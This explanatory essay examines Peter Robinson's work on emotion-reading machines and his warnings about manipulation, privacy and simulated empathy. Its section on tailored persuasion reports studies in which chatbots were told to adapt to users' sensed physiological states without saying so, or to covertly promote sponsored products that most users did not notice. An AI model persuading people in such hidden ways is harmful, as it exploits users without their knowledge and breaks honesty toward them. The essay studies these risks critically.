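# Peter Robinson on the ethical risks of machines that read and simulate emotion

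## Robinson's work on emotion-reading machines and the record of his public statements

Peter Robinson is a British computer scientist and an emeritus professor of computer technology at the University of Cambridge. His research group built systems that estimate what people feel or think from their faces, voices and movements, and worked on robots and cartoon figures that display emotion. From 2006 onwards he spoke publicly about the harm such machines could do. He was concerned about manipulation by sellers, privacy, and people treating a machine as a companion when it has no feelings. In the same years he promoted the technology for autism therapy, medicine, teaching and safer driving.

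Robinson's field is affective computing, the study and building of computer systems that recognise, interpret or express human emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the field and first set out the idea in a paper in the mid-1990s. She told Communications of the ACM that a journal "roundly rejected" the paper, and that one reviewer thought it belonged in an in-flight magazine. She turned it into a book, *Affective Computing* (1997). Much of the book was conjecture, since cameras were rare and no software could analyse a face in real time. Picard reasoned that a program able to tell when someone is interested, bored or confused would respond more intelligently. In *Computation of Emotions*, Robinson (2014) credits her with the observation that computers must be able to recognise and express emotion to communicate well with people, on which his own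 work depends.

### From desks to faces

Robinson worked on computer graphics before he turned to emotion. He read mathematics at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, according to his *Curriculum vitæ*, and wrote a doctoral dissertation on graphic design with computers. He then spent his career in the university's Computer Laboratory, where he took up a personal chair in 2005. In the 1990s he and his students built desks and whiteboards fitted with cameras, so that people could work on ordinary surfaces while a computer tracked what they did. His account of his work on the University of Cambridge's *Research* page presents reading emotion as a further use for the same equipment, with the camera now pointed at the user.

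Rana el Kaliouby, one of his doctoral students, did the most to make this work. She moved to the MIT Media Lab and later co-founded Affectiva, a company that turned emotion recognition into a commercial product. Carmakers paid for part of the Cambridge research. Toyota gave £190,000 between 2005 and 2008 for work on monitoring drivers, and Robinson was a consultant to the company in those years. Jaguar Land Rover gave £571,000 between 2015 and 2017. Robinson became emeritus and director of research in 2019, and his University of Cambridge profile dates his retirement from full-time employment to 2022.

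### How the system works

Robinson uses "mental state" broadly, for feelings such as anger and for states of thought such as confusion or interest. Affective inference means estimating such a state from outward signs. Most earlier programs sorted faces into six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In *Mind-reading machines*, El Kaliouby and Robinson argue that more complex states are more useful to a computer because they come up more often when people interact. These states are harder to detect because people convey them through a sequence of movements, and a still image may miss them. Psychologists use "mind-reading", the term in the title, for the everyday skill of working out other people's mental states from their behaviour.

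The process begins with a digital video camera and a commercial program that finds 24 points on the face and follows them from frame to frame. Facial expressions don't move some of these points, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, so their movement shows how the head is turning or tilting. The shape and colour around the mouth and eyebrows show whether the lips have parted or the brows have gone up. El Kaliouby and Robinson call these small movements "actions" in their 2005 technical chapter, *Real-Time Inference of Complex Mental States from Facial Expressions and Head Gestures*. The system registers them every five frames, or about six times a second.

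The head going up is only part of a nod, so the next stage analyses runs of actions lasting about a second. It uses hidden Markov models, a statistical method for recognising patterns in sequences, to calculate the probability that each of nine gestures has just occurred. The gestures include nodding, shaking the head, smiling, puckering the lips and raising the eyebrows.

The last stage estimates six mental states: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure. It looks at two seconds of video at a time, because el Kaliouby and Robinson had found that people cannot reliably judge such states from anything shorter. Each state has its own dynamic Bayesian network. This is a probability model in which something hidden (whether the person is in that state) changes over time and leaves visible traces (the gestures). Leaving out the symbols for the learned parameters, the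 model for a state X and a set of gestures Y is:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

The first factor on the right is the probability of seeing those gestures if the person is in the state, or if the person is not. The system learns it by counting how often each gesture occurs in labelled examples. The second factor is the probability of the state before the system considers the new gestures, and it depends on the system's estimate a moment earlier. The same smile can therefore lead to different conclusions at different points in a conversation. Because the six networks run separately, the system can also detect two states at once. In one example, an actor performed "discouraging", and the system assigned a probability of 0.75 to disagreeing, the correct class.

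El Kaliouby and Robinson also measured how much each gesture helps identify a mental state, by subtracting the gesture's probability when the state is absent from its probability when the state is present. The largest difference was 0.42, for a head shake as a sign of disagreeing, and the difference for a nod as a sign of agreeing was 0.28. Because even the best single gesture is a weak guide, they combined several over time.

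### What the accuracy figures measure

The system learned from the *Mind Reading* DVD, which the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his team made to help people with autism recognise expressions. The DVD covers 412 mental states in 24 groups, all performed by actors. Ten judges watched each clip, and the makers kept it only if at least eight agreed that the label could fit, so the system learned from performances clear enough for strangers to recognise.

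El Kaliouby and Robinson used 100 of these clips, each eight seconds long, for the version they describe in *Mind-reading machines*. They report that it was right 90% of the time on clips of actors and 65% on clips of non-actors. They do not state whether the actors' clips used in the test were different from those used in training. This matters because a program usually does better on clips it was trained on.

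The non-actors were sixteen people attending a computer vision conference in Washington in 2004. They agreed to pose for several mental states, and el Kaliouby and Robinson note in *Demonstrations of mind-reading* that nobody told them how to act these states. So the 65% also comes from posed expressions, only less skilled ones. The drop of 25 percentage points suggests that much of the system's success depended on the clarity of professional acting. Neither test shows how well the system would do with someone who was really confused or bored and was not trying to show it.

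In the same work, 20 people labelled the videos that the system had labelled, and the system did as well as the top 6% of them, or about one person. Adams, Baltrušaitis and colleagues later shortened this on the research group's main page, *Emotionally intelligent interfaces*, to a computer "as accurate as the top 6% of people", a much larger claim than a panel of 20 can support.

Robinson himself went on citing a third figure, 77%. It comes from an evaluation he and el Kaliouby published in 2004, in which the system had to tell apart the six states listed above, again in acted clips from the DVD. Those six cover 29 of the DVD's 412 mental states. In his 2014 overview, Robinson gave the average false positive rate (how often the system reported a state that was not there) as 4.7%, which he later rounded to 5%. A random guess would be right about one time in six, so 77% is a real achievement,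 but on a narrow task. Comparing it with the 90% does not show progress or decline, because the two figures come from different sets of clips.

His group ran similar tests on other signals. One program used about 170 features of speech, such as pitch and tempo, to distinguish nine emotional conditions with 70% accuracy. Another identified emotions from body movement with 81% accuracy, using about 1,200 samples of people performing four actions in four emotional styles. Robinson judged this comparable to human observers' accuracy.

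### Where Robinson spoke about ethics

The public discussion began in the summer of 2006, when Robinson and el Kaliouby took the system to the Royal Society's science exhibition in London. They invited visitors to help train it, BBC News reported in *Computers 'set to read our minds'* (2006). A report in Arab News (2006) quoted Robinson's example of a computer that picks the right emotional moment to sell something, and Time took up the same point in an article about marketing and the brain. On their web page, el Kaliouby and Robinson wrote that they were exploring the ethical and privacy issues of the research, and asked, without answering, whether people want machines to watch them and understand their emotions. In a similar short passage on its main page, the research group admits that such systems "do raise ethical issues" and then turns to applications with clear benefits.

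In 2009 Robinson helped to organise a Royal Society meeting on the computation of emotions. The abstract of the paper that he and el Kaliouby published from it lists uses in commerce, education, security and therapy, and ends by noting that there are "important issues of privacy and personal expression" to consider. The description of Robinson's 2013 public lecture, *Machines in the Image of God*, contains almost the same sentence and adds a religious question. He wrote that machines that recognise and express emotion bring people a step closer to making machines in the image of God, and asked whether that was a step too far.

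The Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge hosted that lecture, and much of what Robinson has since said about ethics comes from the same setting. Between 2015 and 2018 he took part in one of the institute's research projects with the doctor John Wyatt and the anthropologist Beth Singler. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project as part of a larger programme on human flourishing. In *Human identity in an age of machines*, Wyatt, Singler and Robinson name two developments of particular concern: humanoid robots that are becoming hard to tell from people, and increasingly realistic simulations of compassion and empathy.

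Robinson's fullest available statement is *Fixed points in a changing world*, a book chapter published in October 2019 that grew out of a talk he gave in Vancouver in December 2017. Most of the chapter explains the technology, and only the last few pages discuss ethics. There he calls the feelings that machines display "synthetic emotions" and attributes the dangers of machines to the motivation and competence of the people who make them.

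Robinson later wrote two pieces for Christian readers. In July 2021 he contributed the introduction, on computer technology, to *The Robot Will See You Now*, a collection on artificial intelligence and Christian faith that Wyatt edited with Stephen Williams. In April 2025 the journal *Faith & Thought* published his essay "Synthetic emotions and the imago Dei" (*imago Dei* is Latin for "image of God").

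Robinson has several hundred publications, but his record on this subject is thin. The University of Cambridge's *Publications* list for him contains no full treatise on persuasive machines and nothing that discusses the selling example at length. He returned to the same few points over many years, usually in a paragraph or two. He was often addressing listeners who shared his faith, so some of his reasons are religious. Readers who do not accept those reasons have to ask which of his conclusions would stand without them.

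The gap is widest in the lectures. Only one entry in the list since 2003 has "ethical" in its title, a talk for a Faraday short course on robots and religion in September 2016. The university's media service holds a recording of nearly 39 minutes of this talk, Robinson's *Ethical Implications of Emotionally Responsive Machines* (2016), but the one-line description names the course and gives none of the argument. The service also holds a 76-minute recording of Robinson and Wyatt's public lecture *God, Artificial Intelligence and Humans* (2018), again with a description that gives none of the argument. An audience member who wrote about that lecture for Share Radio (2018) remembered a discussion of relationships, personality and who is responsible for what a robot does, but did not record which speaker said what.

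## Manipulation, privacy and the limits of reading emotion

Robinson's main example of harm is a computer that could "pick the right emotional moment to try to sell you something". When he gave it to Reuters in June 2006, it hardly sounded like a warning. Reaney (2006), who wrote the story, put the quotation straight after reporting that Robinson and his collaborators foresaw uses ranging from better driving to advertising that suits people's moods. In the longer version that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed, Robinson explained how this might work. A webcam would film the visitor to a website, software would work out the person's emotional state, and the website would use the result to choose its advertising or products. He said that anyone who did not want to reveal much could cover the camera.

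Robinson and his colleagues treated selling as an ordinary use elsewhere too. On their web page, el Kaliouby and Robinson complain that existing computers have "little persuasive power" and say the group is looking at mind-reading to support online shopping. Robinson's July 2007 slides on their system list "Sales assistant" among its applications, between online learning and video indexing. Time, not Robinson's group, introduced the idea as "an even more intrusive technology".

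On the research group's main page, however, Adams and colleagues use almost the same sentence as their only example of an ethical issue. The page has no date, so this may not reflect a change of mind. Its list of press coverage runs to September 2013, but the sentence may be years older. The two framings are also compatible, since a seller would want such a machine for the same reason that a customer might fear it.

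### When influence becomes manipulation

Good shop assistants read customers' faces to judge when to try for a sale, and Robinson did not explain what would make it worse for a computer to do so. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a study of British adults by researchers at four UK universities, brings together several definitions of manipulation, all concerned with a person's freedom to reflect and choose. The legal scholar Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's thinking or feelings for the manipulator's ends. Cass Sunstein, who writes on public policy, considers influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. Neither definition covers ordinary persuasion, such as a seller pointing out that a coat is warm and half price, because this gives the buyer reasons to weigh.

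Manipulation is hard to separate from helpful adaptation. Suppose a shop waits until a customer is sad to make an offer, and a car holds back phone calls when its driver is overloaded. Both systems detect a passing state and act on it without giving a reason. Robinson proposes such a car in *Fixed points in a changing world*, and says it might let drivers continue in the wrong direction until they have recovered their composure. The car would then be withholding information that drivers normally want, and on Sunstein's test alone it looks little better than the shop.

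The two differ in how they affect the person's next decision. The car postpones a decision until the driver can make it well, while the shop brings one forward to a time when the customer may make it badly. The car also serves the driver's own aim of arriving safely, and most drivers would probably accept the arrangement if someone explained it to them. A customer who found out that the shop had waited for a low mood would have good reason to object. But with a small design change, such as blocking every call except an offer from the manufacturer's own garage, the car would be doing much the same as the shop.

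Robinson never said that the right moment is a sad one, and a seller might do better with someone who is excited. Whatever the mood, the argument behind his example needs four premises:

1. A machine can infer the customer's passing state from outward signs.
2. That state changes how readily the customer accepts an offer.
3. The seller gains from purchases that the customer would not make on reflection.
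4. The customer does not know that the offer depends on the state.

El Kaliouby and Robinson assert the first two themselves when they write that mental states "shape the decisions that we make". The conflict of interest varies between businesses. A shop that depends on repeat customers has some reason to avoid sales that people regret, and a website owner who expects to see each visitor once has much less.

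### What people did not choose to tell

Watching someone's face can wrong them even if nobody sells them anything. El Kaliouby and Robinson asked whether people want machines to watch them without mentioning selling. In 2009 they paired privacy with "personal expression", and Robinson did so again in his 2013 lecture, both times without explaining the second phrase. One possible meaning comes from their web page, where they predict that mind-reading machines will bring "exaggeration, disguise and deception" into people's dealings with computers. Someone who knows that a computer is assessing their face may start to perform for it, and so lose the freedom to frown at a screen without consequences.

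Collecting a signal differs from inferring something that the person did not choose to disclose. Someone who joins a video call has agreed to show their face, but not to let the company know that they are bored or unsure. In the webcam system that Robinson described to Reuters, the website would need only the visitor's emotional state, not the picture. A rule against storing images would not affect that system, even though the website would have learned what the visitor might want to keep private.

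None of the four premises above requires the seller to know who the customer is. McStay (2020) examines the privacy implications of systems that infer emotion without identifying anyone. According to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studies the social effects of AI, shops were already using estimates of shoppers' mood and interest in 2019 to choose what to show on public advertising screens. Robinson's advice to cover the camera does not help shoppers here, because the shop owns the camera.

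In an American poll that year, 15% of people found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how the public responds to advertising displays, and 54% did not. The Partnership on AI points out that the objectors may have disliked the reading of emotions or the identification of individuals, and the poll results don't show which.

### How much a face reveals

In 2006 Robinson told Reuters that his system could identify a wide range of mental states "just by pointing a video camera at someone". He was more cautious in his 2019 chapter, where he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever be able to "point a camera at somebody and read their emotions". He probably had some of this caution earlier, since he and el Kaliouby warn on their web page, where the press coverage stops in 2008, that no "code-book" exists for translating faces into mental states.

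Robinson writes that inferring someone's mental state is "not a precise science". People routinely misread each other, and he thinks it foolish to expect computers to be more accurate. He also rejects the popular belief that a few coordinates can measure an emotion exactly. That belief grew out of an experiment in which the psychologist James Russell asked people to arrange 28 emotion words around a circle. The two main dimensions, how pleasant and how active a feeling is, accounted for only 46% of the variation in the results.

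Robinson's remedy is for the designer to choose perhaps half a dozen conditions that matter for one task and train the system to tell them apart. For a driver these might be comfortable, pleased, bored, drowsy, concentrating, confused and upset, and the system must also be able to return "none of these". Each condition covers five to ten of the finer emotion concepts from Baron-Cohen's list. The system then attaches a "signal strength" to each inference so that any other system using it can account for the uncertainty.

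This is good engineering, but it protects people only if whoever receives the inference has a reason to be careful. A car that acts on a wrong inference may distract its driver, so its maker should require a strong signal before the car acts. A seller loses very little by showing an offer at the wrong time, so it can act on a weak one.

Even a system with respectable test results can be wrong more often than right when it looks for something uncommon. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of a website's visitors are sad, that the system detects 77% of them, and that it wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Of 10,000 visitors, 500 are sad, and the system flags 385 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 who are not sad. The share of correct alarms is therefore:

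385 / (385 + 475) ≈ 0.45

More than half of the alarms are false. About 79% of alarms would be correct if 20% of visitors were sad, but only about 13% would be correct if 1% were sad. These calculations use Robinson's published figures of 77% and 5%, but the 77% is his system's overall accuracy across six states, so using it as the detection rate for a single state is a simplification.

Sadness was not one of those six states, and even for the six, the right answer can be uncertain. According to the 2007 slides, a panel of 18 people labelled the videos of conference delegates with an average accuracy of 54%, and reached 85% agreement on only 11% of the videos. The automatic system scored 80% on the videos where the panel agreed, well above its overall result.

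Robinson is more confident about basic emotions such as fear and happiness. He writes that the way people infer them from faces is "universal and unchanging". His evidence goes back to Charles Darwin, who asked his house guests what emotion they saw in photographs by Guillaume Duchenne, a French scientist known for stimulating facial muscles with electric shocks. Robinson and two colleagues repeated the exercise online about 140 years later and got the same labels.

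A widely cited 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reached a very different view. According to the Partnership on AI's summary, they questioned the science behind universal facial expressions and found insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Darwin's exercise measured whether viewers agree with one another. Viewers can all call a face frightened when the person feels no fear, and an extreme case is a face whose muscles someone has moved with electricity. Agreement among viewers therefore can't establish whether people who feel an emotion usually show it in the same way, which is what matters for a seller or a machine.

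Robinson could reply that a criticism of still pictures does not apply directly to a system that follows movement. But the labels on the system's training clips also record what viewers thought a face meant.

Unreliable machines can still do harm. In the illustration above, a seller who makes an offer to the 860 flagged visitors reaches 385 sad people, whereas an offer to 860 random visitors would reach about 43. Most of the flags are wrong, but the targeting is still about nine times better than chance, which may be enough for the seller. If Barrett and colleagues are right about everyday faces, that advantage shrinks, and more of the harm comes from misjudging people. A shopper wrongly labelled sad may only see an odd advertisement, but a job applicant has more to lose. The Partnership on AI reports that employers were already using software to assess applicants' moods in automated video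 interviews.

### Does tailoring make persuasion stronger?

The next premise is that a seller who knows someone's state can influence them more. The largest test of personalised persuasion supports this only weakly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. In some conditions the models received information about the person, such as their starting opinion, their written reasons for it, or their age and party. This personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than one point under any method. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive.

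Robinson, though, was worried about moods, which unlike age and party change during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to his example. Its 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. Each person had four conversations. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

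Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Overall, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. These differences are large, but they come from a very small group and do not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. Whenever Wei and colleagues removed the measurements, they also removed the instruction to adapt. That instruction may explain much of the difference by changing the chatbot's style, since it asked fewer questions when sensing was on. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate would have been a more informative comparison.

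Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person can do worse than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale (2026)* found this in both of its donation studies, while messages that fitted the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one. A seller who writes to a cheerful customer as if they were sad may therefore lose the sale. A seller who only changes the timing of an offer runs less risk, because nothing in the offer reveals the mistake.

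The experiment that looks most like Robinson's example involved no emotion reading. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Only 22.3% of the people in the chatbot group reported noticing any bias, which strongly supports the premise that customers do not know what is happening. But when Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop.

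It is less clear whether the chatbot harmed these people. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. When offered a dollar in place of their book, participants who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the rest to keep the book. After Salvi and colleagues revealed the persuasion, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. A real seller would promote whatever earned the most, so the conflict of interest could be greater outside the experiment. The result also suggests that Robinson's example describes the danger too narrowly, because a seller whose chatbot can nearly triple how often people choose sponsored products through conversation alone may have little need to read faces.

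### What the British public fears

The research for *On manipulation by emotional AI* began in 2021 with ten focus groups, in which 46 people discussed a fictional story about emotion-reading technology in everyday places. The researchers did not ask about manipulation, but participants raised it in two settings, social media and children's toys that respond to a child's feelings. One older man gave an example very similar to Robinson's about selling. He suspected that such a toy would detect signs that a child was struggling so that the company could "push another product". Others welcomed the technology, and one woman said she liked the advertising Facebook chose for her.

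A survey of 2,068 UK adults followed in the summer of 2022. People were divided on the toys, with 38% comfortable and 34% uncomfortable, but 68% were concerned about where the data on a child's emotions would go and who might use it, with advertisers given as an example. In a second question, 59% were uncomfortable with the use of faked videos and automated accounts to promote political and social causes. That question concerns emotionally powerful messages, which a sender can produce without reading anyone's emotions. Neither question covered a shop that times its offers to an adult customer's mood, so the toy result is the closest the survey comes to Robinson's concern. The survey measured people's fears about manipulation. The researchers found very few studies on whether reading faces or voices gives anyone the power to manipulate, and they regarded the question as unresolved.

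## Simulated empathy and human attachment to machines

Robinson fears that people will mistake a machine's display of feeling for real feeling. This concern does not depend on a seller being involved or on the machine reading faces accurately. In *Fixed points in a changing world*, he writes that robots able to recognise and display emotions "may simulate empathy but do not experience it", and he warns against "the trap of thinking that humans can have meaningful relationships with machines".

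Someone who comforts a bereaved friend usually notices the grief, shows sympathy and feels something too. Robinson's laboratory built machines to do the first two. In his view, the machines feel nothing, however convincing their display of sympathy becomes.

### The comparison with a psychopath

Robinson adds that a person who recognised and displayed emotions without understanding them "would be called a psychopath". His point is that even in humans, skilled emotional behaviour is little proof of concern for others. A charming person may care nothing for the people they charm, and a charming robot gives no better evidence of care. He then writes that public confusion about robots could be as troubling for humanity as psychopaths moving freely in society. He is comparing psychopaths to the confusion rather than to the robots, so the warning is mainly about a mistake that humans make.

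A psychopath who charms someone often wants something, such as money or control. Robinson denies that machines want anything, and writes in the same chapter that people may use them for evil acts without the machines having evil intentions. A companion robot is therefore less like a psychopath than like an actor with someone else's script, although an actor has feelings to draw on and the robot does not. The important questions are who wrote the script and why.

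Robinson also moves from saying that robots do not *experience* empathy to describing a person who does not *understand* emotions, but a doctor may understand a patient's fear without sharing it. Psychologists commonly describe psychopaths as able to work out what others feel but unmoved by it, which suggests that they lack concern rather than understanding.

Rosalind Picard described a harder case in an interview with Christopher Watkin for a podcast of the Gospel Coalition, a Christian organisation. A therapist advised her group at MIT on empathy while it was building its first software companion, which would encourage people to exercise through five minutes of chat a day. The therapist's method, which was close to a formula, was to rephrase what the client had said and add a word for the emotion. The therapist told Picard that she recognised the method when her own therapist used it, and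 that it still worked on her. Picard concluded that therapists were empathising "without feeling anything".

Nobody would call a therapist a psychopath for using an empathetic formula without feeling the empathy. She knows what distress is, has chosen to help and is responsible for the result, none of which is true of a chatbot using the same formula. The lack of feeling therefore can't be the only problem with simulated empathy.

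A writer in the Church Times (2022) also calls AI systems psychopaths, but blames designers for leaving out the things that lead people to cooperate, such as emotions, intuition and conscience. Robinson could hardly accept synthetic emotions as the solution, since he thinks they will mislead people.

### From a display to a misplaced bond

Robinson never sets out his reasoning about attachment step by step, but his remarks fit together like this:

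1. A meaningful relationship requires experience on both sides.
2. Machines have no experience.
3. People respond to a machine's emotional display anyway, much as they would to a person's.
4. People can therefore form bonds with machines that are not the relationships they seem to be.

Friendship and love plausibly require experience on both sides, because being loved means that what happens to you matters to someone. Robinson argues only briefly that machines have no experience. He writes that systems linking sensors to motors under automatic control are not sentient "in any real sense" and are unlikely to become so by themselves. Picard is as confident that present computers have no experience, but does not rule out that people might one day create consciousness on some other physical basis.

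Even if every step of Robinson's argument is right, it shows only that the bond is one-sided. People love houses, characters in novels and relatives who have died, and these attachments are not all mistakes. To show that a bond with a machine is bad for someone, Robinson also needs to show, for example, that the person may believe something false about the machine, give up human company for it, or become easier to manipulate.

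A case from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, helps to test these possibilities. Wyatt (2019) retells it in *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*. Miriam, an elderly woman living alone in a care facility, felt low after a difficult exchange with her son. She stroked Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby seal, and told it that she could see it was sad too. Paro turned its head and purred, and Miriam took comfort from it. Turkle commented that the robot had understood nothing and that Miriam "was in fact alone".

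Miriam did believe something false, but whether she lost anything by it depends on what would have happened without the robot. If the staff gave it to her so that they could skip a visit, she lost that visit. The harm is much harder to identify if she would otherwise have had nothing to do that afternoon.

### Evidence from Robinson's laboratory

Robinson's group produced some of the evidence that people respond to such displays. People often show empathy by unintentionally copying one another's facial expressions. In work published in 2010, Laurel Riek, Philip Paul and Robinson investigated whether a robot could use the same effect by copying a person's head gestures in real time. Robinson reports in a one-sentence summary that conversation was better when the robot mimicked the person than when it moved at random. He does not give the size of the effect or say whether the copying improved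 the conversation or the random movement made it worse.

A machine can copy a nod without estimating what the nod means. If mimicry is enough to create rapport, a robot can win people's goodwill without the difficult inference that Robinson worked on for much of his career.

In a 2009 experiment, Riek, Robinson and two colleagues showed people film clips of robots and studied how much empathy they felt. Robinson reports that people tended to feel more empathy for robots that more closely resembled humans. The experiment measured a passing reaction, and lasting attachment may work differently. People also feel for film characters they know to be fictional, so the result does not show that the robots deceived anyone.

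A machine also does not have to look human to have this effect. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants watched simple moving shapes and described them as living beings, mostly people. He also mentions the Tamagotchi, a crudely animated digital pet that gave its owners a strong urge to look after it. Wyatt adds that most companies avoid exact copies of humans, which people often find creepy, and aim for something cute and childlike. The pattern in the film clips may therefore not extend to the most lifelike robots, and a warning limited to humanoids would not cover Paro.

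Robinson's group wanted its displays of emotion to be effective. It used Charles, a robotic head with 28 motors in place of facial muscles, and el Kaliouby and Robinson describe their goal as improving people's dealings with computers "through empathic responses". Robinson's University of Cambridge publication list includes a 2015 talk, "Computing with emotions", at Aldebaran Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Pepper. In the chapter where he warns about simulated empathy, Robinson also imagines a robot that helps to care for elderly people at home, and says it must reassure patients and carers "through its own expression". He does not discuss how this fits with his warning.

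One way to reconcile them is to separate what a display shows about a machine's behaviour from what it suggests about its feelings. Suppose a robot detects fear in a patient it is about to lift, slows down and shows a calm face. The patient would be right to take the face as a sign that the robot will go gently, and to feel reassured by it, but wrong to conclude that the robot cares. The same face gives both impressions, though, and neither experiment suggests that people distinguish between them.

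### Who deceives whom

Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that designing any robot for a social role deceives its users, because robots can never be real social partners. Prescott cites their argument in criticising a milder set of British principles for robotics, under which makers should not exploit vulnerable people through deceptive design and should make clear that a robot is a machine. Wyatt discusses a similar rule for conversation, the "Turing Red Flag" law that the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed in 2015. It would require designers to prevent people from mistaking an autonomous system for one under human control. A chatbot might have to remind its users in every conversation that they are talking to a simulation.

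Such a reminder tells users that no human is present, but they may still feel that the machine cares. If so, they may be deceiving themselves. An article from the William Temple Foundation argues that users of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend, deceive themselves when they shape the chatbot to suit their own demands and then pretend it is an independent person.

People can pretend without deceiving themselves, though. Prescott points out that film audiences suspend disbelief and respond with real emotion while knowing they are watching a film. What people do after talking to a chatbot is a better guide to whether they are only pretending than what they say during the conversation. For example, someone who stops seeing friends out of loyalty to a chatbot is no longer only pretending.

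People can also disguise their feelings from a machine. For example, a patient might smile at a care robot so that it will not alert a nurse. This has little to do with attachment. El Kaliouby and Robinson predicted that deception would enter people's dealings with computers, but they did not specify who would deceive whom, so their remark is not an early warning about simulated empathy.

### What depends on Robinson's faith

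Robinson's broadest claims about relationships are religious. He believes that God made humans for relationships with God and one another, and that the image of God lies in those relationships and in humanity's rule over the world. By that standard, robots are a poor image of humans because they have no relationship with one another or their makers, and no spiritual life. Following Wyatt, he also cites the Nicene Creed, a statement of Christian belief from AD 325, which describes Jesus as "begotten not made". Robinson writes that humans are begotten and machines are made, so they are "entirely different".

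A reader without this faith can accept much of the argument. Whether present machines feel anything doesn't depend on religious belief, and experiments can show how people respond to them. If the machine feels nothing, the bond is one-sided. The reader can also agree that relationships are central to a good life without believing that anyone designed humans for them. But this secular argument holds only while machines have no experience, whereas the argument from "begotten not made" would rule out companionship with any machine, however it worked.

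The phrase is also hard to use this way because the creed applies it to Christ, and Robinson writes that God "made mankind", so by his own account humans are made as well. Outside theology, the phrase describes how something came to exist, which does not establish what it can feel. Prescott notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the idea that robots cannot be conscious simply because they are artefacts.

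The machine-learning expert Lionel Tarassenko has offered a reason that does not depend on origins. In a talk at the Faraday Institute, reported by Laver (2025) in *Warning over AI ‘deception’*, he said that humans physically experience pain and joy and that a chatbot cannot, although some people can be fooled into believing it does. He also appealed to the image of God, but someone could hold that feeling requires a body without being religious. The need for a body would count more clearly against a chatbot than against a robot with sensors for touch and damage.

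### Persons and rights

Robinson calls it a "category error" to treat machines as persons. A category error applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, as in asking what colour a number is. The term therefore implies that no machine could be a person, not just that no present machine is one. Yet Robinson also writes that there is "little likelihood" of machines acquiring sentience by themselves, which treats sentience as unlikely rather than impossible. The weaker claim, that no present machine is a person, is enough for his argument.

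Robinson rejects the movement for robot rights because robots are not free agents. He calls them "merely remotely controlled by their human designers", and says that following directions is not the sort of responsibility that earns rights. This is one of his weaker arguments. Babies have rights before they have responsibilities, and laws protect animals from cruelty because animals can suffer. His description of robots as remotely controlled also fits poorly with his own remark that machine learning lets designers give less precise guidance, with unintended consequences. A better argument would be that robots feel nothing, and so have no welfare for a right to protect.

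That reply depends on the claim that machines feel nothing. Prescott takes seriously the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people could unknowingly build robots that can suffer. He does not claim that this has happened, but he thinks ethicists should ask how anyone would know if it had.

Wyatt expects that criminal law will have to restrict the use of sex robots, because acting out violence and abuse on humanlike machines could harm the people who do it. His argument does not require the robots to have any rights.

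### The case for bonds with robots

Prescott makes the strongest case against Robinson's view of attachment, although he was not writing about Robinson. He works on robotics and psychology at the University of Sheffield, and discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots. He distinguishes what robots are from how people see them. The British principles are based on the assumption that people will see a robot as a tool unless its design misleads them. Prescott thinks people may see it as more than a tool even when its machinery is obvious.

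Robinson suggests that some bonds with machines may resemble attachment to a car or a phone, while others may be closer to the relationship with a pet, in which caring for the animal is itself rewarding. A companion robot might matter to someone because it can remember what they did together and talk about it. He argues that people can have "an authentic and meaningful emotional response" to a robot without believing that its inner states are like their own.

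Robinson also thinks that people see more in robots than is there, and Prescott accepts that most robots of his time were little more than tools. They disagree mainly about whether people's attachment to robots has value.

Robinson could reply that having real feelings for a machine does not mean having a real relationship with it. A film may move viewers deeply, but they do not think the characters know them, and the film ends after two hours. A companion robot responds to its owner individually and is still there the next morning, so the owner has fewer occasions to step back. When it talks about an outing they shared, only the owner experienced it. The robot may still do its owner good, as keeping a diary may, but the owner would be wrong to call that benefit companionship.

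This reply leaves Robinson with no clear secular reason to object if the owner benefits, understands what the robot is and still sees other people. His warning is stronger for people who cannot easily keep in mind what the machine is, such as Miriam or a young child. Wyatt describes Turkle's finding that children knew robots were not alive in the way animals are, but often considered them "alive enough" to be a friend.

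### Companion chatbots

Robinson developed these views mainly about robots with faces. His 2019 chapter mentions text-based systems only in passing, and says they "empathize with their users", which his argument denies. His 2025 essay, *Synthetic emotions and the imago Dei*, mentions ChatGPT, and he writes in the abstract that such systems have led to speculation that sentient machines already exist. He places this speculation alongside stories of robots taking jobs, holding beauty contests for people and escaping from a laboratory, and then turns to the Bible for guidance. This grouping suggests that he sees talk of sentient chatbots as more public confusion, though he gives no verdict in the abstract.

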